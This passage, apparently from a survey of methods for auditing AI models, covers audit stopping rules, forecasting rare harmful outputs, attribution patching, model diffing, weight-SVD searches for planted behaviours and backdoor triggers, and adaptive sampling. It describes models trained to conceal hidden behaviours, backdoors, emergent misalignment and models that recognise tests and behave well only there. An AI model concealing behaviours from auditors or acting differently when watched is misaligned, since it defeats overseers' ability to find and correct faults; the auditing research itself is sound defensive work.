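Li and colleagues tested the rule on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 types of failure. The rule took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new type was below 10%. By the zero-failure bound, 30 clean sessions would have been enough. The rule took longer because the agents kept failing in new ways, and the true chance of a new type fell slowly, from about 15% to below 10%. The length of an audit therefore depends on how varied the model's failures are as well as how common.

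They also examined using a fallible automatic judge for most of the labelling while the auditor obtains correct labels for a random sample. One version of the rule reduced the number of correct labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but it required 8,943 sessions. This is useful if expert hours are scarcer than queries. The method fails if the auditor never checks some kinds of session that the judge has passed, because failures that the judge always misses in those sessions would go undetected.

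### The model's null and the auditor's null

A bet can show that a model is unsound but not that it is sound, since an auditor who loses the bet may have looked in the wrong place. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by testing two opposing claims at once. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a fixed share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the model's average score is below a threshold *q*.

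The "model's null" is the claim that the model has no failure mode. An auditor who rejects it has shown that the model is not robust. The "auditor's null" is the claim that the auditor's search strategy will have settled on failing groups by the time it has examined *m* cases, and will stay on them. The auditor chooses *m*, a minimum budget, beforehand. An auditor who rejects this second null reports that the model has passed the audit.

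The paper proves three theorems about this arrangement. Theorem 1 covers an ideal auditor, whose strategy is certain to close in on a failing group eventually if one exists. For this auditor, the two claims become exact opposites as *m* grows, so a pass means that the model has no failure mode. For a weaker auditor, both claims can be false, because the model may have a failure mode that the auditor never finds. A pass is then correct about the audit but misleading about the model.

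Theorem 2 shows that no valid test can usefully certify a pass before case *m*. Suppose *m* is 40 and the auditor has found nothing in the first 39 cases. In one possible future, the strategy finds a failing group at case 40 and stays on it. In another, it never finds one. The first 39 results are the same in both, so a test that stops before case 40 must pass the model equally often in both. If the test wrongly passes the model at most 5% of the time in the first future, it can correctly pass the model at most 5% of the time in the second.

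Failing a model and passing it therefore take very different amounts of work. With a required accuracy of 90%, the auditor in the earlier example could declare a failure after three answers. To certify a pass, the auditor must place a second bet, this time on the model, starting at case *m*. The fastest possible bet is that the model never fails. This bet multiplies the stake by 1/0.9 after each success and loses everything at the first failure, so the stake exceeds 20 only after 29 correct answers in a row. (This is the zero-failure bound again, since 3/30 is 10%.) With *m* at 40, the earliest possible pass comes at case 68. If the deadline falls before case *m*, the auditor may prove a failure or reach no conclusion, but cannot certify a pass.

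Theorem 3 allows the auditor to run both tests side by side, each with a threshold of 20, and keep the overall chance of a wrong rejection at 5%. The auditor doesn't have to make each test stricter, as is normally necessary when running two, because the two claims cannot both be true.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. They simulated right and wrong answers rather than using a real model's, with a threshold of 85% and a weakness in chemistry of varying severity. The simulated model got 25–40% of chemistry questions right in the most severe case and 60–77% in the mildest. They ran each setting 100 times, with *m* at 40 and a limit of 250 questions. Their adaptive auditor retrained a group of small neural networks after every answer to predict where the next failures would be.

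The bet that combined adjustable odds with many starting points detected failures most often. An auditor who knew the weakness in advance needed 15–25 questions. Auditors who followed a fixed plan, such as sampling equally from every subject and level, often passed the flawed model. When the model had no weakness, every method usually passed it, but the better auditors took longer because they kept finding the hardest questions. The results were similar with *m* at 10 or 70.

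The other experiment used a real system, which extracts facts about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. Experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, above the threshold of 83%, so an audit of the average would have passed it. But agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories and fell below the threshold in 11 of them. The adaptive auditor came to sample the weak categories more often (the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84). The same type of bet again needed the fewest cases, apart from an auditor that had been told which categories were weak.

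These results are encouraging for finding broad weaknesses, but the 11 weak categories made up 39% of the comparisons, whereas a hidden behaviour's trigger may occur only once in thousands of prompts. That is far below the 5% minimum share in these experiments, so a model could have the behaviour and still satisfy its null hypothesis. An auditor can lower the minimum share, but will then usually need a larger *m* and a better search strategy.

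### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

All of these methods count failures, so they will probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in ten million queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce many refusals and one harmful answer. They measure the probability that each query produces the behaviour, even if no sampled answer shows it, and examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

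Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above e^(−10), or 0.005%, of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability above e^(−5), or 0.7%. The exponent has halved, and if it keeps halving, the worst query in 10,000 will produce the behaviour about 8% of the time (e^(−2.5)), and the worst in 100,000 about 29% (e^(−1.25)). In practice, they fit a straight line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale and extend it.

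They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because it takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for key information, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

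The forecasts can also help divide an audit budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many attack queries and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, while always choosing whichever option was better more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

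Later tests have given mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a query will get a harmful answer. The method alters the target model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model. The paper also reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 attempts.

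Angell and colleagues then accurately forecast the worst case among unseen queries, but the test was fairly easy. They had 25 rewrites of each of 309 queries and randomly assigned 30% of the rewrites to the evaluation set, leaving 70% as the unseen queries. For nearly every unseen query, the evaluation set therefore contained another rewrite of the same original.

The forecasts did worse on natural prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took toxic prompts from real users and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. For one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though it covered only about eight times as many prompts as the evaluation.

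They trace the errors to three causes. Some error is noise from having few high scores. The true curve may also bend rather than follow a straight line. The most dangerous cause is a rare kind of input missing from the evaluation set, because the line then describes only the common kinds and the forecast is too low. Fitting the line better cannot solve this if a model's scores on common inputs carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model to make its worst cases predictable, but warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

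Auditors can also try to measure a rare probability directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by breaking a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, an event with a chance of one in a million might consist of three steps, each with a chance of 1 in 100 given the one before. An auditor can estimate the probability of each step from a few thousand samples.

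### When another hour costs more than it saves

An auditor can use these rules to judge when the evidence supports a claim, but not whether the claim is worth the effort to establish. An economic rule addresses this by having the auditor stop when another hour would avert less expected harm than it costs. This is the marginal-value rule, with the minimum value of an hour set by its cost rather than by a fixed budget.

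Suppose a behaviour has a prior probability of 2% and a λ of 0.05 per hour, like behaviour A in the earlier example. It would do $10 million of harm if it went undetected, the developer could prevent this harm once an auditor found the behaviour, and an hour of auditing costs $500. The first hour averts about 0.02 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $10,000, of expected harm. Each hour without a find lowers the probability that the behaviour is there. After about 60 hours, the probability has fallen to 0.1%, and another hour would avert only $500 of expected harm, which is what the hour costs. If the harm were ten times greater, the audit should last about 46 hours longer.

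An audit's rate of discovery can help estimate the value of continuing. In Böhme's example, the expected wait for a new path grew from about a minute and a half after 12 hours to 15 minutes after 24, and six more days of testing raised the estimated share of paths found by only about two percentage points. He suggests a tester might reasonably stop after the first day. In an AI audit, though, the last few problems found could be the most harmful.

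The economic rule also works only if the harm has an upper limit. Li and colleagues note that if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage, no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm from unseen failures. An auditor who uses the rule for catastrophic behaviours is therefore assuming a figure for the worst case. And because the rule weighs costs, it can end an audit of a low-stakes model long before anyone could claim the model is sound. The auditor should then report the bound that the evidence supports, however weak that bound is.

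### What no stopping rule covers

Every guarantee in this section applies only to the inputs that the auditor sampled from. An auditor who knows how these differ from the inputs in use can correct for the difference. For example, an auditor who tests coding tasks twice as often as users request them can give each coding failure half the weight. But no weighting can make up for a kind of input that the tests never include. Small differences can also matter a great deal for rare events. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the model handles enough queries.

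A weak auditor is just as hard to correct for. The 5% error rate in Zhou and colleagues' method limits how often the auditor wrongly rejects a claim, but it doesn't measure how good the search was. In the GPQA simulations, the fixed plans followed the rules and still passed flawed models.

Evaluation awareness also weakens the zero-failure bound. If a model recognises 80% of tests, regardless of their content, and behaves well in them, only about 400 of 2,000 clean trials could have revealed a failure, so the bound rises from 0.15% to 0.75%. If the model recognises every test, the trials put no bound on its failure rate in use, however many are run. The auditor seldom knows the recognition rate, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

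Sampling from ordinary use avoids much of this problem, and e-processes suit it because they have no fixed end. An auditor can keep the same bet running after release and raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20. But *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* points out that users change their behaviour in response to a system and find new uses for it. A bound based on one month's sessions therefore applies to the next month only if people keep using the model in much the same way.

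## Experiments on choosing layers, heads and features

On a network of moderate size, researchers can test every component with a slow method as well as a quick one. They can then measure how often the quick method ranks important components too low.

### Testing one component at a time

The slow method is activation patching, which uses two prompts that differ in one respect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used the prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Jessica". In the contrasting prompt Ashley gives the drink, and the expected answer is "Michael". To test one attention head, the auditor takes four steps:

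1. Run the first prompt and record an output measure, such as how strongly the model prefers "Jessica" to "Michael".
2. Run the contrasting prompt and save the activations of every component.
3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite this head's activation with the saved one and let all later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the original output measure from the new one. The difference is the head's effect.

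The auditor has to repeat the third step for every component and every pair of prompts, and each repetition takes one forward pass (a run of a text through the network). A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,120 heads, so testing them all takes 5,120 passes for one pair of prompts and 512,000 for 100 pairs. There are far more neurons, the single numbers that a layer computes. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, if every position in a 1,024-token prompt counts separately.

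### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. Let *a* be a component's activation on the first prompt, *a*′ its activation on the contrasting prompt, and *M* the output measure. The exact effect is *M*(*a*′) − *M*(*a*). Over a short distance a curve stays close to its tangent, so

effect ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) × d*M*/d*a*.

If the activation is a list of numbers, the auditor multiplies entry by entry and adds the results. Two forward passes give *a* and *a*′ for all components. One backward pass, the procedure that calculates gradients during training, gives d*M*/d*a* for all of them. Three passes therefore produce an estimate for each of the 5,120 heads.

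Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimate to decide which components to check first. The auditor sorts the components by estimated effect and patches them exactly, starting with the highest estimate. This soon exposes any overestimates. An estimate that is far too low is worse, because the auditor never reaches that component.

Such a false negative can arise when attention is saturated. An attention head gives each earlier position a weight, calculated from scores, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose there are only two positions and the first one's score is higher by *s*, so its weight is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Let the output measure be five times this weight. On the first prompt *s* is 8 and the weight is 0.9997. On the contrasting prompt *s* is −2 and the weight is 0.12, so the true effect is 5 × (0.12 − 1.00), or −4.4. But at *s* = 8 the gradient of the output measure with respect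 to *s* is only 0.0017. Attribution patching multiplies this gradient by the change in *s*, −10, and gives −0.017, about 260 times too small.

Effects can also cancel. Suppose a component raises the output measure by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the approximation overstates the second effect by 11%, it gives −9.99 for that path and 0.01 in total, making the component look a hundred times less important than it is.

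Kramár and colleagues developed a method called AtP\* that fixes both faults. For attention, it recomputes the weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. In the first example, this gives −0.88 × 5, the correct value of −4.4. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a ten-layer network, this would raise the estimate in the second example from 0.01 to about 1.1. These extra backward passes mean that AtP\* needs noticeably more compute on a single pair of prompts. They also help less when the auditor averages over many pairs, since effects seldom cancel in the same way on all of them.

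The same paper gives a way to estimate how large an effect the ranking may have missed. The auditor sets aside the top components, 1,024 in the paper's experiments, and patches random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, the auditor compares the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that do not. A statistical test gives an upper limit, at 99% confidence for example, on the largest effect among them. Like the zero-failure bound, this limit falls as the auditor tests more subsets. The method assumes that effects roughly add up when the auditor patches several components together.

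### From components to connections

Edge attribution patching applies the same estimate to the connections between components. Researchers use it to find circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a task. A later version uses integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. In the saturated example, the average gradient at five evenly spaced points (*s* = 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1) is 0.446. Multiplying this by −10 gives −4.46, close to the true −4.40. Using five points takes about five times as much computation as using one.

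*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on four tasks: completing sentences like the one about Jessica, addition and subtraction (one task), and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Each method ranked a model's connections. The researchers kept the top-ranked share, at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100%, and replaced the activity on all other connections with activity from a contrasting prompt. They then measured the distance between the remaining circuit's preference for the right answer and the whole model's, and averaged it over the ten sizes. An average of 0 means the two preferences matched at every size. The table gives some of the results.

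| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
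| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average but not consistently, and the simpler estimate did slightly better on the hard science questions. Choosing whole components worked poorly partly because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing connections, which quickly uses up the permitted size.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that the other methods approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it was slow. They also point out that it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of changing many together.

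In September 2026, a newer method led the benchmark's public leaderboard with 5.6 points, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method, introduced in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learns the ranking of components by trial instead of calculating it from a gradient at fixed points. Every component starts with the same score. At each training step, the method draws a random number *k*, leaves roughly the *k* highest-scoring components intact, and blends the others with their activations on a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

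Those points come from a different measure, on which higher is better, and Arora and colleagues criticise the measure they used. It has no upper limit, because a circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. It also gives most of its weight to large circuits, so a random ranking scores about 0.25 points from circuits between half the network and all of it alone. An auditor wants a short list, so the paper proposes a second measure that gives small circuits more weight, and the new method also does well on that one.

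A more basic concern is that the scores researchers give circuits may be unreliable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four search methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit that scored better on a standard measure was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. The likely cause is that replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. When the researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases of this misranking, the ranking reversed in 96.

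How much this matters depends on the replacement values. In a separate test, Geng and colleagues took circuits from earlier research on four tasks and made variants of the same size by swapping some components for others. When the replacement values came from other prompts, the wrongly preferred circuit agreed with the model 1 to 4 percentage points less often. When the values were zeros, the gap reached about 25 points on two of the tasks. An auditor can therefore avoid the worst errors by taking replacement values from contrasting prompts, but should not read much into small differences on a leaderboard.

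### What the quick ranking misses

Recall is the most useful measure for triage. It is the share of truly important components that the quick ranking puts near the top. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured recall by comparing attribution patching with exact patching of every head. On the names task in GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads. On a task about comparing years, its top five heads overlapped with the true top five by only 70%.

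One of the misplaced heads, in layer 4 of GPT-2, responds to repeated names. It ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. An auditor who examined only the estimate's top 20 would have missed this head, which earlier researchers had identified as part of the mechanism.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change, not to the component's own curve, so repairs confined to the component and its immediate surroundings leave much of the error in place. Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the approximation, ½ × (*a*′ − *a*)² × d²*M*/d*a*², which takes another backward pass. Several such steps raised the overlap on the year task from 70% to 83%, and the correction worked on models with up to 9 billion parameters. However, a single step can overshoot, and on one task in a small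 model it raised the error from 22% to 47%.

When the extra term is large relative to the original estimate, the estimate may be unreliable. In the saturated example, the extra term is five times the estimate. Adding it moves the estimate only from −0.02 to −0.10, still far from −4.4, but a ratio of 5 shows that the auditor should test the component exactly. On one 410-million-parameter model, Zhang and Wang flagged every component with a ratio above 0.3. This caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

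Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, study how to divide a fixed number of exact tests among a model's components. Their method reserves some tests for a representative sample, rather than using them all on the components with the largest estimates, because the errors on one prompt are often in the same direction. In Gemma 2 9B, where a layer has 14,336 neurons, they tested 256 neurons exactly. They drew 64 of these from across the whole ranking and used the median error in that sample to correct the estimate for every untested neuron. The other 192 tests went to the neurons with the largest estimates.

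This reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on the largest estimates alone. The sample has to be representative, because the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings when the researchers took the median error from the top-ranked neurons instead. On the names task, the whole procedure took 2.7 seconds per layer, compared with 125 seconds for exhaustive patching.

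The gain is smaller than it appears for an auditor who only wants a short list, because both plans already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. In a related experiment on attention heads, a lower average error once came with slightly worse recall. That experiment also tried to learn each head's typical error from earlier prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, this learning took more effort than it saved in every setting, and at the smallest budget it produced a net saving only after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts. A short audit should therefore use its exact tests on the top of the list.

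Component size may help explain why the estimate had near-perfect recall for neurons but misplaced heads in GPT-2. Kramár and colleagues expect it to work best for small components, whose effects are closer to linear, and are less confident about whole layers. But models have so few layers that an auditor can patch them all. A model with 80 layers needs only 80 passes per pair of prompts.

### Ranking features

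A single token activates only about 18,600 (100 in each of 186 places) of the roughly 48 million features available for Gemma 3 27B. A feature that is inactive on both prompts has no effect on the difference between them, so the auditor needs to rank only the features that are active on at least one.

An attribution graph organises this ranking for a single prompt. Its nodes are active features, and its links are estimates of how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. An auditor can start from a suspicious answer and follow the strongest links backwards. Zhang and Wang caution that the autoencoder adds its own curvature, but they did not measure how much error this causes in such graphs.

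Researchers also dispute whether features are the right unit. Mueller and colleagues tested how well different units isolate a specific concept, such as the position of the correct answer in a list, and found features no better than individual neurons. Features still have an advantage for triage because an auditor can often tell what they represent.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a search for features involved in emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. The researchers used an autoencoder with 2 million features from a middle layer of GPT-4o to compare activations before and after training on bad advice. Several of the features that increased most were related to misaligned personas, and several of those that decreased most were related to a helpful assistant. Further tests linked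 both groups causally to the model's behaviour. An auditor who sorted only by increase would have missed the second group.

Ranking features by how much the harmful training changed them requires a copy of the model from before that training, and a feature can change a lot without affecting the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead use attribution to rank features by their estimated contribution to a particular misaligned answer. To use this method, the auditor must already have such an answer.

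### Inspecting only what training changed

Model diffing compares a model with an earlier version of itself. Anthropic likens it to programmers reviewing an update by reading the 50 lines that changed instead of the million unchanged ones. This can greatly narrow the search, but it cannot find a problem that the earlier version already had.

The comparison can also use the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* tests a method that needs no autoencoder. Let Δ*W* be the difference between one of the model's weight matrices after and before fine-tuning. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes it as

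Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …,

where each term responds to one input direction *v*, writes to one output direction *u*, and has a strength σ. The terms run from strongest to weakest. The method, SVD rank truncation, keeps the first term of every matrix, discards the rest, and adds the result back to the original model.

The researchers hoped the first term would contain the planted behaviour and the weaker terms would contain the later training to conceal it, though they admit they had no strong theoretical reason to expect this. They tested the idea on the 56 AuditBench models, where one term was usually much larger than the others. They gave each truncated model 15 general prompts inviting it to confess to unusual traits. An investigator agent read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, and a separate model judged whether any matched the planted one. The researchers ran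 the whole experiment nine times.

The results depended almost entirely on how the model had learned the behaviour. The agent succeeded 85% to 98% of the time on models that had learned it from documents describing the behaviour, but 18% to 38% of the time, no better than ordinary prompting, on models that had learned it from example conversations.

Much of this gap reflects how often the models confessed before they were trained to conceal, which was in 59% of cases for the document-trained models and 10.5% for the conversation-trained models. At best, truncation undoes the concealment training, and a model can confess only to what it can describe, so truncation has much less to recover in the conversation-trained models. Anthropic reports that the stronger kind of concealment training brought confessions below 2% for both groups, so truncation does recover something that direct questions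 miss.

The benchmark also suits the method unusually well, because each model has a single hidden behaviour and all 56 acquired it through LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that allows only simple changes to each matrix. The researchers also tried the method on a model trained to exploit the 52 mistakes of reward models described earlier. With one term, the agent's ten guesses included none of the 52 mistakes. With two or three terms, they included three mistakes, and at three terms the agent began to mention reward models. The auditor therefore also has to choose how many terms to keep without knowing the hidden behaviour.

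Other tests of weight differences have had mixed results. *Weight Diff SVD for LLM Monitoring* reports near-perfect detection of when a model is using a backdoor, a hidden behaviour switched on by a secret trigger. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), a related method for distinguishing harmful fine-tuning from harmless ranked a harmful case above a harmless one only 57% to 66% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. The first method monitors a model in use and works only if the trigger appears, while the second is meant to assess a model before anyone has seen it misbehave. This difference matters for triage because auditors usually have to make that earlier assessment.

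*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) searches for a backdoor's trigger by ranking every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in weights acts on it. The raw ranking is misleading because it mostly reflects the original model. Two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in at least five harmless fine-tunes, and it recovered nothing without this step. An auditor who lacks such a comparison group may spend limited effort on changes that any training would have caused.

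Auditors can also compare two models without examining their internals. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a later account of the truncation study, adds a method that exaggerates the differences between the two models' next-word probabilities, so that words the model would normally leave out appear in its answers. This method matched the results of truncation, and it also worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the original model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model comparing outputs did about as well as a method using autoencoders, and tended to describe differences at a more general level.

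An audit that compares two models can find differences between them and still miss the one that matters. In *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents*, investigator agents that could question both models did better than agents with only one model when the change was subtle. But on a model with a secret behaviour, they found real differences and missed the intended one. The researchers attribute this to the test model's training, which had changed other things as well. Real training also changes many things at once, so a real audit could fail in the same way.

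### Silent components, harmless components and small models

If a component has the same activation on both prompts, *a*′ − *a* is zero, and so is its effect, whether estimated or measured by exact patching. A better approximation therefore can't help. In the AuditBench models that flatter only Anthropic staff, for example, the components that recognise such staff may score zero if neither prompt mentions an employer. The ranking will then be correct for those prompts but won't help find the behaviour.

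Averaging over many prompts is only a partial remedy. If a component has an effect of 6 on one pair of prompts out of 120 and none on the others, its average effect is 0.05. Kramár and colleagues found components like this that responded only to one particular name. An auditor looking for rare triggers can rank components by their largest effect as well as their average. Weight-based diffing has had mixed results, but the best argument for it is that it avoids this problem in principle, because a change in the weights is there whether or not any prompt activates it.

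Single-component tests also miss backups. If two heads do the same job, overwriting either one may change little, and later components sometimes compensate for the loss. Auditors can address this by testing components in groups, as Kramár and colleagues do with random subsets and Arora and colleagues do when they learn a ranking. Group tests are more realistic, but the auditor then has to do more work to find out which component mattered.

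Even a perfect ranking would measure how much a component matters to an output, not how harmful it is. The heads that pick out "Jessica" are important but harmless. An auditor can choose an output measure that reflects harm, such as the model's preference for a deceptive answer over an honest one. The top components are then at least relevant to deception, although many will handle grammar or recall facts that both answers need. This method works well for explaining a bad answer that someone has already found, but much less well for finding out whether the model gives bad answers.

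Most of the evidence also comes from small models and familiar tasks. The models in Mueller and colleagues' comparison had at most 8 billion parameters, and the tasks had short, known answers. Zhang and colleagues found that their correction still reduced errors by 14% to 18% in models of up to 32 billion parameters, which is encouraging about size, but they used the same sort of task. An auditor looking for sabotage during a long piece of work has no single next word to measure. Finding out whether a better ranking leads to better audits calls for tests with planted behaviours.

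Arora and colleagues partly address the problem of locating behaviours that take more than one word. They had another model judge whether each answer was a refusal, and used those judgements to learn which of the weights changed by fine-tuning mattered most to refusal. Resetting 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before fine-tuning stopped the model refusing requests, while it kept its other abilities. The same approach could locate the source of a subtler behaviour if the judge can recognise it and the auditor has prompts that bring it out.

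## Experiments on choosing inputs

Before tracing a behaviour through a network, an auditor needs prompts that bring it out. Prompts chosen to find as many failures as possible can be poor for estimating how often the model fails in use, and vice versa.

### Four ways to spend 200 queries

Suppose a company's model handles two kinds of request. Ordinary requests make up 90% of the total, and the model mishandles 1% of them. Payment requests make up the other 10%, and the model mishandles 20% of them. The overall failure rate is 2.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%). An auditor with 200 queries knows how common each kind of request is, but not how often the model fails on each.

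With uniform sampling, the auditor gives every request the same chance of selection. About 180 will be ordinary and about 20 will concern payments.

With stratified sampling, the auditor divides the requests into groups, called strata, and decides how many to draw from each. The simplest choice is to sample each stratum in proportion to its size. A better one is Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes as sampling each stratum in proportion to *N*·*S*, where *N* is the stratum's size and *S* is the standard deviation of its results. If a share *p* of requests fail, *S* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is zero when all results are the same and highest when half are failures. In the example, *S* is 0.1 for ordinary requests and 0.4 for payments, so Neyman allocation assigns 138 tests to ordinary requests and 62 to payments.

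The auditor has to estimate *S* from a pilot, and *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small, noisy pilot made the result worse than an equal split. For example, a pilot of 20 ordinary requests would contain no failures 82% of the time, and the formula would then assign no further queries to ordinary requests, which make up 90% of the model's work.

With importance sampling, the auditor tests some inputs more often than they occur in real use and corrects for this afterwards by weighting each result. The weight is the input's share of real use divided by its share of the tests. If payments make up 10% of real use but 80% of the tests, each payment failure counts as one eighth of a failure and each other failure counts as 4.5.

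In adaptive search, the auditor uses earlier results to choose what to test next. Many of the techniques come from the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler must balance trying new slot machines against returning to those that have paid out. Suppose an auditor using such a search soon finds the weakness in payments and ends up testing 160 payment requests and 40 ordinary ones.

| Plan | Ordinary | Payment | Failures found (average) | Uncorrected failure rate | Standard error after correction |
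|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 180 | about 20 | 5.8 | 2.9% | 1.2 points |
| Stratified by size | 180 | 20 | 5.8 | 2.9% | 1.1 points |
| Neyman allocation | 138 | 62 | 13.8 | 6.9% | 0.9 points |
| Importance sampling or adaptive search, 80% payments | 40 | 160 | 32.4 | 16.2% | 1.5 points |

The adaptive search finds more than five times as many failures as uniform sampling, but its uncorrected failure rate is too high by the same factor because its mix of requests differs from the mix in use. Weighting the failures to match the mix in use corrects the rate. The 32 payment failures then count as 4 and the 0.4 ordinary failures as 1.8, giving 5.8 failures in 200 queries, or 2.9%.

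The corrected estimate is still less precise than the one from uniform sampling, as the last column (typical random error) shows. It relies on only 40 ordinary requests, so a single failure among them raises it by 2.25 points. The plan that finds the most failures is therefore the worst of the four for measuring how common they are. The bets described earlier, called e-processes, remain valid when an auditor searches adaptively, but they test a claim about the model and do not by themselves give its overall failure rate.

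Large weights are the main danger of importance sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the auditor's sampling gives too little probability to some of the ways a model can fail, their weights can become so large that the estimate collapses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead samples only from the original model, and periodically shifts the budget towards partly written answers for which the model's internal activity suggests that a failure is more likely.

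### Bandit methods

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) used a bandit method to find serious failures in a simulated airline's customer-service agent. They had 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o agent on 70 scenarios and gave each scenario a fixed impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. They replayed the trials 30 times in different orders to see what each method would have found.

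The method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate. After *n* trials with *f* failures, the average of this distribution is (1 + *f*)/(2 + *n*). The average is 67% for a scenario that has failed three of four trials, 50% for an untried one, and 8% for one that has passed all ten of its trials. Before each trial, the method draws a random value from each scenario's distribution, multiplies it by that scenario's impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest result. An untried scenario can therefore still be chosen if its random value is high. One version also predicts failure rates from features of the scenario, such as whether it involves a payment.

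With 50 trials, this version found failures worth 215 impact points out of a maximum of 250, compared with 62 for uniform sampling. It used 2.8% of its trials on scenarios that never failed, compared with 34% for uniform sampling. The advantage shrank as the budget grew. With 700 trials, the bandit found nearly everything and uniform sampling found 81%.

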